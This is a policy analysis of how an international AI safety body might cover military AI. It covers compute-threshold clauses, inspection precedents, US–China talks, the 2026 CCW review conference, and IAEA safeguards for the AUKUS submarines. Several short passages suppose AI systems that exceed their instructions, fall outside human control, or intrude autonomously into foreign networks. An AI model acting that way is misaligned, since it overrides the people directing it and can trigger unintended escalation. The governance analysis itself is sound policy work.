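A threshold clause applies regardless of user or purpose. With an illustrative number, it might read, "No party shall begin a training run of more than 10²⁵ operations, or allow anyone under its jurisdiction to begin one, without the body's approval." *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft, has this structure, binding each state and "any entity within its jurisdiction". For runs that need approval, the body could demand all the training code and data and an estimate of the operations required. Its staff would see the data under supervision and could not take storage devices away. They could ask for copies of the model during and after training, and order a pause if its behaviour worried them.

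The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes a similar system in *Keep the Future Human* (2023). The custodians of AI hardware would report its computing use to national authorities and to an international agency modelled on the IAEA. Later, the hardware would send this information to the agency directly. The agency and its members would agree on limits, which would have legal force in each country. International standards could also apply to models below the limit but above some lower threshold, and they would cover running a model as well as training it.

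A threshold could instead be based on what a model can do. MIRI's drafters would prefer this, but they write that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training, so they use computing power as a proxy. A capability threshold would therefore take effect only after the body had tested a trained model. It would cover a defence laboratory that made a commercial model more dangerous with a little extra training, which a limit on large training runs would miss. But the body would need access to the finished model, which a ministry would probably guard more closely than anything else.

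The remaining version bans particular acts for everyone. A rule might read, "No party shall use AI to attack another state's nuclear command systems unless a person has ordered that attack." The body could demand very little in advance. After an incident it could ask for an explanation, collect evidence from the victim and publish what it found. China's 2022 proposal on autonomous weapons was a very narrow ban of this kind.

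MIRI's draft pairs its ban on superintelligence with a threshold clause because nobody knows how much progress it would take to create superintelligence. Bans work better without such a clause when a victim would notice a violation.

### One training run under each clause

Suppose a training run uses 10²⁶ operations, which would take about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips four months. A company might train the model for sale, the same company might train it under a defence contract, or a defence laboratory might train it in a classified data centre. The table shows whether each clause, as worded above, would cover the run in each case.

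| Clause | Company, for sale | Company, under a defence contract | Defence laboratory, in a classified data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempts military users | Yes | Yes, but not the copy that the armed forces operate | No |
| Exempts declared military uses | Yes | No, if the government declares it; yes again if the company sells the model to civilians | No, if the government declares it; an undeclared run would break the rules |
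| Covers every run above a threshold | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the body would need a way to check |
| Bans listed acts | No, only banned uses of the model | No, only banned uses of the model | No, only banned uses of the model |

If the agreement exempts military users, the company with the defence contract can avoid coverage only by becoming part of the state. If it exempts declared uses, the company can avoid coverage without changing its staff, chips or building, once a ministry has signed a form.

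The form has some value, since other members learn from it that a run has moved from civilian to military use. If a country declared two military runs one year and twenty the next, its rivals would know that developers were moving to military work, even without knowing what any model could do. The drafters would have to require a separate declaration for each run. Otherwise, a ministry could exempt all its future work in a single letter. Some governments would still refuse, because even a bare declaration reveals that a secret programme exists.

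Only the threshold clause covers the training run in all three cases. This matches the danger, because the model is the same whoever trains it. The ban on listed acts covers none of the runs, so it could not stop a laboratory from losing control of a model during training. It would still apply if the army later used the model in a forbidden attack.

A mandate could cover armed forces for some functions and not others. It could require everyone, including armed forces, to report the theft of a model above the threshold, but exempt military users from needing a licence to train one. Defence ministries would then have to admit embarrassing losses, and the body would know of some military dangers that it could not prevent.

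### Thresholds age quickly

Better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with less computing. MIRI's drafters cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given capability has fallen threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take about 4 × 10²³ in three years, far below the threshold in the sample clause. After four years, about 120 chips could match the example's four-month run on 10,000 chips in the same time. Those chips would cost less than $4 million at 2025 prices.

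Progress can also come in jumps. The drafters cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

One response is to let the body change the limit. *Keep the Future Human* would let the agency lower it to compensate for better algorithms. MIRI's draft lets the head of the technical body change a threshold immediately if delay would be a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. Either the United States or China could veto that approval, and a government whose defence laboratory was in the middle of a run above the new limit would have a strong reason to do so.

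A lower threshold covers more universities and small companies, which makes the agreement harder to defend at home. MIRI's drafters would slow the rate at which the threshold becomes outdated by restricting research that makes training more efficient, although they call such restrictions "normally a bad idea". These restrictions would extend the rules for armed forces from a few large data centres to the daily work of military researchers.

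The objection that a number will become outdated is decisive if the number is fixed in a founding treaty that members can rarely amend. It is weaker if the number is in an annex that the body reviews every year and no single member can block a change. Securing that last condition would be difficult, because the United States and China would be reluctant to join without a veto.

### Classified runs need inspection rules

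A threshold clause has little force in a classified data centre unless someone can check compliance. A June article (Uppsala University, 2026) describes three existing models of inspection. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, American and Soviet inspectors watched the gates of each other's missile plants. About 100 international civil servants enforce the Chemical Weapons Convention for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. The article adds a fourth model, likely a hybrid.

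The missile treaty is the most attractive precedent for a defence ministry, because inspectors could weigh vehicles leaving the plant, and sometimes X-ray them, without going inside. That worked because missiles had to leave by road, but a trained model can be sent out over a network cable. MIRI's drafters think monitoring a data centre's power, heat and network traffic from outside would give some clues, but reasonable assurance would probably need some combination of cameras, mechanisms in the chips and inspectors on site.

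Their draft sets rules for inspecting a suspected site. The host country would have to grant access within 24 hours of the council's decision. In the meantime, foreign officials could watch the site and check people and vehicles leaving it. The host and the country that requested the inspection would both have to approve the inspectors. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

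These rules address some of a general's worries, but other rules in the draft would alarm him. The technical body would pass everything it learned to Washington and Beijing unfiltered, so a Chinese military laboratory that declared a run would in effect be declaring it to the Pentagon.

An earlier version of the text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, would protect secrets better. The agency would keep information about declared runs to itself unless it found a violation. A run could go ahead if the agency neither responded to the declaration within 30 days nor extended the deadline. But a majority of a 15-member council could order an inspection, so neither great power could block one alone. Washington and Beijing would probably want the confidentiality of the earlier version and the veto of the later one. A body with both would know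 a good deal about military runs but could do little when a great power broke the rules.

History suggests that any clause requiring inspections would be hard to get. Uppsala University (2026), in a September article, counts 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, one of only two such agreements from the 2010s, expired in February 2026 without a successor. The count shows that governments have lost interest in new inspections, but not that inspection has stopped working, since many of the old ones continue. The way older inspection bodies treated armed forces is better evidence for an AI body's mandate than the number of new treaties.

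### Two tracks

If neither great power will admit inspectors, governments could create a civilian body and make separate arrangements for military AI. The civilian body would license and inspect companies, while armed forces would deal with weapons, nuclear command and incidents through their own agreements and channels. Unlike simply excluding military AI, this two-track option would have states agree on the military arrangements as part of the same bargain, without waiting to see whether the civilian body works.

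The UN already discusses civilian and military AI separately, but neither set of talks has any power over armed forces. The military track would not have to be one large treaty. In May 2026 CNAS (2026) urged Trump to move US–China discussions of AI in nuclear operations to the working level, where experts could work out the details. It noted that China had raised AI when the two leaders met in South Korea the previous October, but that no discussions followed.

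### The Sisson and Jiang proposals

The most concrete recent ideas for a military track are two proposals by Melanie Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang, which Brookings published in September 2026. Sisson and Jiang both take part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, which began in 2019. According to The Straits Times, the proposals start from the possibility that an AI system interferes with a nuclear command network or launches a military cyber operation, leaving the other government minutes to decide whether it is under attack.

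Sisson proposes that only people should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications, or on its strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the victim might not be able to tell whether an attack was accidental or ordered.

Jiang proposes explicit red lines, meaning acts that both governments would rule out in advance. These would bar AI from independently deciding to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attacking nuclear command systems, and would also protect energy, finance and healthcare. He wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents. He worries that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake the response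 for an attack and retaliate. A government could use the hotline to say that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

These red lines ban listed acts, and they would apply to armed forces without any international body. They differ in how much they would change. A ban on AI deciding to use nuclear weapons would largely repeat what Biden and Xi affirmed in 2024. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that armed forces are adopting AI rapidly, but not for nuclear decisions. It notes that in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission has the authority to order a launch. If this is right, the ban would require little of either government and prevent little.

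The limits on cyberattacks would constrain armed forces more, because they would restrict operations that militaries may want to automate. They would also be harder to comply with, since a military network can carry both nuclear and conventional orders, and an AI agent inside it might not tell them apart.

A shared definition may be further off than the proposal suggests. The experts in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had been meeting for years, but they decided to write parallel glossaries of AI terms, one by each country's team, rather than agree on a single text. Brookings' *glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, the American half, was meant to help each side understand exactly what the other meant. In an earlier paper, *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao suggests starting with a technical discussion, such as one on the hierarchy of risks that Sisson had proposed.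 She considers it critical that the two countries define red lines and recognise each other's.

Neither government has publicly endorsed the September proposals. Chinese officials may also be slow to use the hotline. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University wrote, in an article quoted by The Straits Times, that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to Washington until the top leadership has settled on a response, "which may take days if not longer". If an AI incident leaves only minutes to decide, the hotline would help mainly after the first decisions.

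### Confidence-building measures

The hotline is a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that reduces secrecy or makes communication easier between rivals without limiting their weapons. An article in War on the Rocks argues that such measures are a better immediate goal for US–China talks on AI than arms control. Both governments want to win the AI race without starting a war by accident. According to the article, a false intelligence report generated by AI nearly led to war between them in spring 2026.

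The article gives several reasons why arms control is out of reach. Great powers have little interest in new agreements, and because AI has civilian as well as military uses, states would struggle to detect cheating and hesitate to reveal what they have. They also do not know how much military advantage AI will bring, so they will be reluctant to give any of it up. Confidence-building measures avoid most of these problems because governments only have to share information or answer a call, without limiting their capabilities.

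The precedents come from the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and Washington used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. The two countries signed an agreement on incidents at sea in 1972. In 1987 they agreed to create Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, and in 2013 the United States and Russia extended the centers' role to crises involving information technology. President Obama used the hotline in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election.

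War on the Rocks also notes that governments can easily abandon a voluntary measure, as Russia did in 2023 when it stopped sharing information about its forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. Negotiating such measures can become an end in itself. Still, a rival that departs from an agreed routine gives others an early warning. Arguello similarly sees cooperation on military AI in general as a practical way to reduce risk where trust does not exist.

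The Cold War model fits AI less well because a government may not know what its own AI agent has done, whereas both captains know what happened when two ships nearly collide. If an agent broke into a foreign network, the government running it might have little to report over a hotline until its engineers had investigated. Confidence-building measures would therefore work better if each armed force also kept good logs and could shut its systems down quickly, which are matters for technical standards.

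### Separate tracks may never connect

The main objection to two tracks is that the officials running each may assume the other is dealing with the hardest cases. The civilian body would not enter military laboratories, and the military channel would handle attacks and accidents, so neither would examine a frontier model that a defence ministry was training. Sisson and Jiang's proposals would not require anyone to report a training run, even if governments adopted all of them.

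Supporters can point to the American–Soviet channel as an example of a channel taking on new subjects. But it took 24 years to get from the hotline to the risk reduction centres, and another 26 to add information technology. Both changes also happened within a military relationship, so they are weak evidence that a military channel would ever share its work with a civilian regulator.

Drafters could link the two tracks from the start by giving them the same definitions and computing threshold, and by setting a date in the founding text for members to review the exclusion. The most useful link would be a transfer notice. When a company handed a licensed model to a defence ministry, or moved a large training run to one, the civilian body would record the date and inform the military channel. The civilian body would not learn how the model was being used, but the run would remain in the records.

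The notice would be easier to arrange in Beijing, where one department of the Foreign Ministry already deals with both subjects. In Washington, someone at the Pentagon would have to be responsible for reading what the civilian side sent.

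## Would Washington and Beijing accept a military clause?

A transfer notice would place a duty, however small, on armed forces, so the body's founding text would need a military clause, meaning a provision that applies some of its rules to them. Neither the United States nor China appears to have received a formal proposal for one, so the best available evidence of whether they would accept it is how they responded to less demanding requests.

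### The record since 2023

For a decade diplomats discussed military AI almost entirely as a question of autonomous weapons, mostly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Boulanin's *Governing the impact of artificial intelligence on international peace and security* dates the change to 2023, when governments began to treat AI as a security concern in its own right and took it to other forums. Since then Washington and Beijing have had several chances to accept limits, either bilaterally or with other countries.

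| Date | Occasion | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | REAIM summit, The Hague | Announced its own Political Declaration there | Has not joined the Political Declaration |
| September 2024 | REAIM summit, Seoul | Took part | Took part, but declined to back the non-binding document |
| November 2024 | Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons | Agreed | Agreed |
| February 2026 | REAIM summit, A Coruña | Declined to sign the non-binding declaration | Declined to sign the non-binding declaration |
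| September 2026 | Final report of the CCW expert group | Joined the consensus | Joined the consensus |
| September 2026 | Trump–Xi summit, White House | Announced an AI dialogue and an incident channel | Said the two countries could continue their AI dialogue |
| November 2026 | CCW Seventh Review Conference, Geneva | Resisted a treaty mandate, then joined the consensus on a weaker text | Joined the consensus on the weaker text |
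| November 2026 | Trump–Xi meeting, Shenzhen | Described an understanding on human involvement, with nothing in writing | Nothing in writing |

The REAIM summits asked the least of governments because their documents are not binding. The A Coruña declaration called for human control over AI systems, clear military command and thorough risk assessment, according to BTW Media. Washington and Beijing have both endorsed similar ideas in their own papers, so the declaration's content does not explain why neither signed.

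Geopolitechs suggests that Washington refused because it fears international rules would slow its development and deployment of military AI, dislikes writing standards with China at the UN, and prefers to make rules within its own alliances. The preference for alliances does not explain the refusal at A Coruña well, since Spain, which hosted the summit, and the Netherlands, which started the series, are both NATO allies. The fear of delay fits better with the memorandum on national-security AI that Trump signed four months later.

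CIGI includes Russia among the military powers that refused to sign at the summit, but Just Security reports that the organisers did not invite Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine. The American and Chinese refusals are more informative because both governments sent delegations.

Votes at the UN show how much support binding rules have elsewhere. In December 2023 the General Assembly adopted resolution 78/241, which affirmed that autonomous weapons must comply with international law, by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions, according to the Vietnamese news site Báo Mới's *Hơn 120 quốc gia bàn về 'robot sát thủ'*. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in the Assembly's disarmament committee that called for negotiating an instrument, according to an International Committee of the Red Cross statement reported by A News. A committee vote and a vote of the full Assembly aren't strictly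 comparable, but support seems to have held up as the resolutions became more demanding. These totals measure the pressure on Washington and Beijing but don't show how either voted.

### The choice before the CCW

The CCW's parties review the convention every five years. Their seventh review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, had to decide whether to start negotiating binding rules on autonomous weapons.

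The parties had been preparing for this decision since 2023, when they asked a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The mandate is quoted in *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, which tracks governments' positions on autonomous weapons. It let the experts write rules without deciding whether those rules would be binding. In September 2025 Brazil, speaking for 42 countries, told the experts that their draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 countries held that view.

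The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The following week, its Dutch chair told a preparatory meeting that the report characterises the weapons, affirms that humanitarian law applies to them and requires control and human judgment over their use, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report also lists ways to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life and measures on responsibility for what it does. Austria complained at the same meeting that the text had lost important paragraphs and that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute.

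The United States and China both accepted this report, since any party could have blocked it. So neither objects to writing about military AI with more than a hundred other governments, as long as the text is not legally binding.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and his judgments reflect that, but the Los Angeles Times describes the same result.

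Løvold writes that a clear majority at first backed a plan to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and that a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. Campaigners had asked for the one-year deadline in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Edwards (2026) reports in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and about a dozen against, including the United States, Israel and Russia. The CCW has only 128 parties, so some of those supporters had no say in the decision.

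Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate had objected in September to non-governmental observers making "politicized" accusations against governments, and had accepted the rules of procedure for that meeting only. The dispute over procedure resumed in November and forced some formal sessions to be cancelled, according to Báo Mới's *Các nước hướng tới quy định kiểm soát 'robot sát thủ'*. Delegates did much of the drafting behind closed doors.

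By Thursday evening every operative part of the proposal was in square brackets, which diplomats put around disputed words. The bracketed alternatives included "consider and formulate", the verbs of the 2023 mandate, for "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" for "protocol". Another sentence suggested that the document would mainly clarify or codify existing law and add new rules only "where necessary". Since at least 2023, American officials had wanted the talks to do roughly that.

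On Friday afternoon a proposal for a "framework protocol" appeared on the screen. Løvold writes that nobody seemed to know what this was, because the CCW is itself a framework with five protocols under it. During the night the majority gave up one term after another to win over Russia and the United States. The proposed wording changed from a protocol to an instrument that delegates would presume to be a protocol, and then to an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".

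At about two in the morning, the draft called for states to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer committed them to a treaty, but Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

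The final text gives experts two years to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They will then recommend to the CCW's 2028 meeting whether the instrument's rules should be legally binding, according to the Vietnamese report *Quy định pháp lý về vũ khí tự hành sát thương* in An ninh Thủ đô.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible, A News reported. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and the founder of Lex International complained of another two-year delay. There was some progress on paper, since the experts may now draft the instrument itself, not only its elements as in 2023. But they must still agree by consensus, so Russia or the United States can block them in 2028 as easily as in 2026.

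### What the conference showed about each government

Russia's stubbornness makes the American position harder to judge. Løvold concludes that Russia and the United States both got what they wanted, and the majority had weakened the text partly to get American agreement. But because Russia held out against the two o'clock draft, the United States did not have to decide whether to block it alone.

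The United States preferred voluntary rules before the present administration took office. At the previous review conference, in December 2021, when Joe Biden was president, it proposed two years of work on a "code of conduct". The proposal received little support, according to Human Rights Watch (2021). A new president might change the tone in Geneva, but would probably still prefer voluntary rules.

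China was less obstructive, though it promised little. In October 2025 its Ministry of Foreign Affairs supported negotiating a legally binding instrument "when the conditions are mature". At the September 2026 meeting China's delegate supported continuing to develop rules within the CCW and asked for a "mutually acceptable mandate", to be reached by consensus. The delegate did not say that the conditions had matured. Løvold blames only Russia and the United States for weakening the text in November, so China may well have been willing to accept a mandate for a protocol. In practice, though, Washington and Moscow also had to accept any such mandate.

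Military powers favor the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) as the forum for discussing autonomous weapons, probably mainly because its consensus rule gives each of them a veto. Russia called it the best possible platform and said that moving the discussion elsewhere would be counterproductive. China considers it the most appropriate forum. To get these governments to accept a military clause, a safety body would probably have to offer them a similar veto, and the CCW shows how little a forum with such a veto may produce.

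The majority has two ways around the veto. A state can propose a protocol in writing under Article 8 of the CCW, and the UN Secretary-General must then ask all parties for their views. If at least 65 agree, a negotiating conference open to every state follows (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). States could also negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as they did to ban landmines and cluster munitions. Either route could produce a treaty, but it would not bind a government that refused to join.

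### What the leaders have agreed with each other

The clearest agreement between the two governments on military AI is the 2024 statement in which Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted in War on the Rocks. The statement still allows AI to detect an attack or advise a president, as does the rule that Guterres has urged on every nuclear-armed state.

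Other governments want the same rule for everyone. Klare reports that many participants in the UN's June 2026 exchanges on military AI stressed that people, not machines, must make decisions about nuclear weapons. That rule would be the easiest military clause to include in a safety body's founding text.

The two governments gave different accounts of Xi's visit to the White House in September 2026. War on the Rocks quotes the Chinese readout as saying that the countries "can continue their dialogue on AI" and jointly prevent misuse, and that AI must remain under human control. The American readout announced a new "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November 2026, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House,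 the two sides also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, though the Chinese passages quoted by War on the Rocks still call it AI.

It is unclear whether the dialogue covers armed forces. The quoted passages from both readouts mention "risks and benefits" but not armed forces. The original American proposal was for the two governments to notify each other of AI-related national security incidents, which could easily include military ones. Berkowitz notes that it isn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what the governments would tell each other. They would have trouble excluding military incidents, because a government that discovers an unknown AI agent in its power grid may not know whether a company, a criminal or an army sent it.

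Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put the American proposal to Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, but neither man oversees his country's military. A clause binding the armed forces would need the consent of both countries' defence ministries, which have more to lose from it.

### Three versions of the Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing it in three ways: that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

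A rule requiring humans to launch major operations would have very different effects from one covering "any military decisions". Suppose a general orders an attack by several hundred drones, which then choose their own targets. The attack follows the first rule because a human launched it. But if choosing a target counts as a military decision, the attack breaks the second rule, and so would some autonomous weapons that the Pentagon's directive permits. Washington is much more likely to have meant the first rule, which would change little in an army whose generals already order its major attacks.

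According to VOA, no written statement from the talks included the understanding, so there is no Chinese text to compare with Bessent's account. His account fits Beijing's usual insistence on human control, so Xi may plausibly have agreed to something similar. But an American official's summary of a private conversation is weak evidence of what the Chinese army has accepted.

Bessent also did not present the understanding as a change in relations. He said American laboratories had to keep their technological lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips four days earlier. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, VOA reports.

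### How far this supports a "no"

Both governments have accepted short principles with each other and non-binding multilateral texts, but in 2026 both declined another non-binding declaration. They probably would not now let an international body inspect or license their armed forces. According to the South China Morning Post, Robin Geiss, the head of the UN's disarmament research institute, said in a speech in Beijing that a global convention on military AI was unrealistic in the present climate, though he saw broad agreement that humanitarian law applies and that humans must control the use of force.

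Washington and Beijing's past refusals are a poor guide to whether they would accept a military clause, because the proposals they turned down offered them very little in return. The proposed CCW protocol would have limited American weapons, but public debate about it centred on legal force and hardly touched on how Washington might verify China's compliance. Signing the A Coruña declaration would have given neither government any information about the other. A safety body might give each something it wants, such as reliable information about the other's largest training runs. How much the Pentagon would concede for that is unknown.

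Sceptics can reply that a body able to supply such information would have to collect it from American laboratories too, which would be far more intrusive than anything the CCW discussed. Governments that resisted a mandate to negotiate may not be ready to accept inspectors. This argument is convincing against inspection and licensing, but less so against alerts, because Washington itself proposed a channel for those.

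REAIM and the CCW deal mainly with how armies use AI, whereas a safety body would deal mostly with how developers train and secure their models. A government could insist on its freedom to deploy drones and still want its rival to secure its most dangerous models.

Trump objects to international regulation of AI in general, so he might well reject a safety body even if it excluded military AI. China has already founded a civilian AI organisation and prefers to discuss military AI in arms control forums, so an exclusion would probably make the body more attractive to Beijing. The political case for an exclusion is therefore weaker, because it assumes that both countries would join in return.

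Governments can also change their minds after an accident. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that he expects deadly AI mistakes to recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". If he is right, the record from 2023 to 2026 is a poor guide to what the two governments would accept after such an error.

### What would settle the question

The best test would be for a group of states to draft a founding text with a military clause and ask Washington and Beijing about each duty separately, starting with the lightest. If either refused to report even the theft of a dangerous model from its armed forces, there would be little point in proposing inspection. If both agreed to that duty, supporters of a complete exclusion could no longer claim that any mention of armed forces would keep the great powers out.

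Until someone makes that offer, a written version of the Shenzhen understanding would help most, especially if both governments published it in matching words. It would show which of Bessent's three versions Xi had accepted. An agenda for the new dialogue that named military systems, or a defence official among the participants, would show that the subject was at least open for discussion. If either government used the incident channel to report a failure in its own armed forces, that would be stronger evidence, because it could have hidden the failure.

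Kenya will host the next REAIM summit in Nairobi in April 2027, according to Just Security. Signing there would require almost nothing of either government, so it would be weak evidence that either would accept a binding clause, but another refusal would make such a clause look even less likely.

The CCW's 2028 meeting will be a harder test, because the experts must recommend whether their instrument should be binding. To accept a binding protocol, Washington would have to abandon a position it has held since at least 2021. Beijing would have to say whether the conditions for a treaty were now mature. Neither government would have to choose if Russia blocked the text first.

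## Did military exclusions weaken nuclear, aviation and chemical bodies?

Governments have already decided how far treaties on nuclear material, aircraft, chemical weapons and nuclear tests should apply to armed forces, and they decided differently each time. These treaties are better evidence on whether an AI safety body should cover military AI than the UN's resolutions on AI, because most of them put real duties on governments. The three tests for a hollow AI mandate (harm, relocation and detection) also apply to these treaties.

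### The IAEA and military purposes

The IAEA is the usual model for an AI body, but it has little authority over armed forces. Under Article II of the IAEA's Statute, which governments approved in 1956, the agency must ensure, "so far as it is able", that nobody uses its assistance to "further any military purpose". This differs from the exclusions in AI texts, such as the one that only requires the UN's AI panel to stay out of the military domain. But the IAEA's duty originally covered only what the agency had supplied or what governments asked it to check, so a country that built its own reactors and mined its own uranium did not have to accept its checks.

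The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) closed most of that gap for countries without nuclear weapons. They promised never to acquire them and to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. The template for these agreements is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153. Inspectors under these agreements check that nobody diverts material to nuclear weapons or other explosives. Some older agreements ruled out any military purpose, according to the IAEA's *Technical Study on Different Modalities of the Application of Safeguards*. The agency thus gained access to whole nuclear industries but gave up objecting to military uses that did not involve a bomb.

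The committee that wrote the template had to provide for military uses other than explosives because the NPT does not prohibit them, according to VCDNP (2023), a research centre in Vienna. Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, blames Italy and Germany for paragraph 14, which he calls a "loophole". In *Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, Rauf (2025) writes that both countries intervened in the NPT negotiations, which limited safeguards to peaceful activities, and then helped to add the paragraph to the template.

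Paragraph 14 lets a state withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for a military use that the NPT allows, such as fuelling a submarine. The state must tell the agency about the activity and confirm that it has not promised to keep the material for peaceful use and will not use it for explosives. The two then agree an arrangement that suspends safeguards only while the material is in the military activity. The agency must know the total quantity and composition of the exempt material, but its consent covers only timing, procedure and reporting, and may not involve "any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity". This resembles an AI clause that exempts declared military uses, except that the state is still bound by its promise not to build a bomb.

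The NPT does not require the five states it recognises as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) to accept safeguards. Each has instead made a voluntary offer, listing civilian facilities that the agency may choose to inspect. President Lyndon Johnson announced the American offer in 1967 and left out facilities with direct national security significance. He wanted to reassure countries such as West Germany that inspection would not put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage.

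The IAEA's mandate fails the harm test completely because it covers no existing arsenal. This matters less than it might, since the agency's job is to stop more countries from getting the bomb, and the five recognised nuclear-weapon states gained nothing by relabelling civilian work as military when they already had legal weapons programmes. An AI body with the same structure would be in a worse position, because the governments with exempt armies would be the ones whose companies train most of the frontier models. Inspectors would therefore be strictest with the countries least likely to cause harm.

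The IAEA's worst failure had little to do with the military exclusion. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at a site they visited regularly. They had missed it because they looked only at the material Iraq declared.

### One submarine core, counted in bombs

Nobody has yet used paragraph 14, but Australia intends to. Under AUKUS, its 2021 pact with Britain and the United States, it will acquire submarines whose reactors run on weapons-grade uranium. Navies keep the size of a reactor core secret. *AUKUS infrastructure, part 5*, an article opposing the choice of fuel on the Australian opinion site Pearls and Irritations, puts it at 200 to 500 kilograms of uranium, about 93% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction.

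The IAEA measures risk in "significant quantities", each roughly the amount of nuclear material from which it cannot rule out someone making a bomb, allowing for losses in processing. For highly enriched uranium, that is 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The table converts the low and high ends of the estimate into significant quantities and, for comparison, does the same for Iran's stock before the Israeli and American attacks of June 2025.

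| Material | Uranium | Uranium-235 | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| One submarine core, low estimate | 200 kg at 93% | 186 kg | 7.4 |
| One submarine core, high estimate | 500 kg at 93% | 465 kg | 18.6 |
| Iran's stock before June 2025 | 440.9 kg at 60% | 265 kg | 10.6 |

tportal's *Nestao iranski uranij dovoljan za deset nuklearnih bombi* provides a check on the method by reporting the IAEA's own estimate that the Iranian stock would be enough for ten bombs after further enrichment. A single Australian submarine could therefore carry about as much bomb material as the stock that worried the agency most. Eight submarines, the number Australia first planned, would carry between 60 and 149 significant quantities. *AUKUS infrastructure* claims that one submarine would hold enough for "dozens" of weapons, which is more than the agency's measure implies, though a skilled designer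 could make a weapon with less than 25 kilograms.

The gap looks even wider because the agency normally aims to detect the diversion of a significant quantity of fresh, highly enriched uranium within about a month, while these reactors run for some 33 years without refuelling. Rauf warns of a "loss of continuity of knowledge", meaning that once inspectors lose track of material, they cannot easily confirm that all of it is still there.

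Australia would find it hard to divert the fuel to weapons, though. It would receive the fuel in finished submarines or in complete, welded power units. To get at the uranium, its navy would have to take a submarine out of service, cut the reactor open and process the fuel chemically. Allies who maintain the same boats would probably notice. The core also becomes less useful for weapons as the reactor burns up the uranium-235. Paragraph 14 is riskier with countries that make their own fuel, because they could claim the exemption for uranium that has not yet reached a submarine.

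### Australia, South Korea and Iran

Australia has given the agency far more than paragraph 14 requires at this stage. The IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024), a report by its director general, says the three partners told the agency about their plan in September 2021. In March 2023 Australia submitted early design information for the facilities it would build, and that May inspectors visited the planned construction site and a naval base. Although no fuel will arrive for years, inspectors have since taken environmental samples and studied satellite images.

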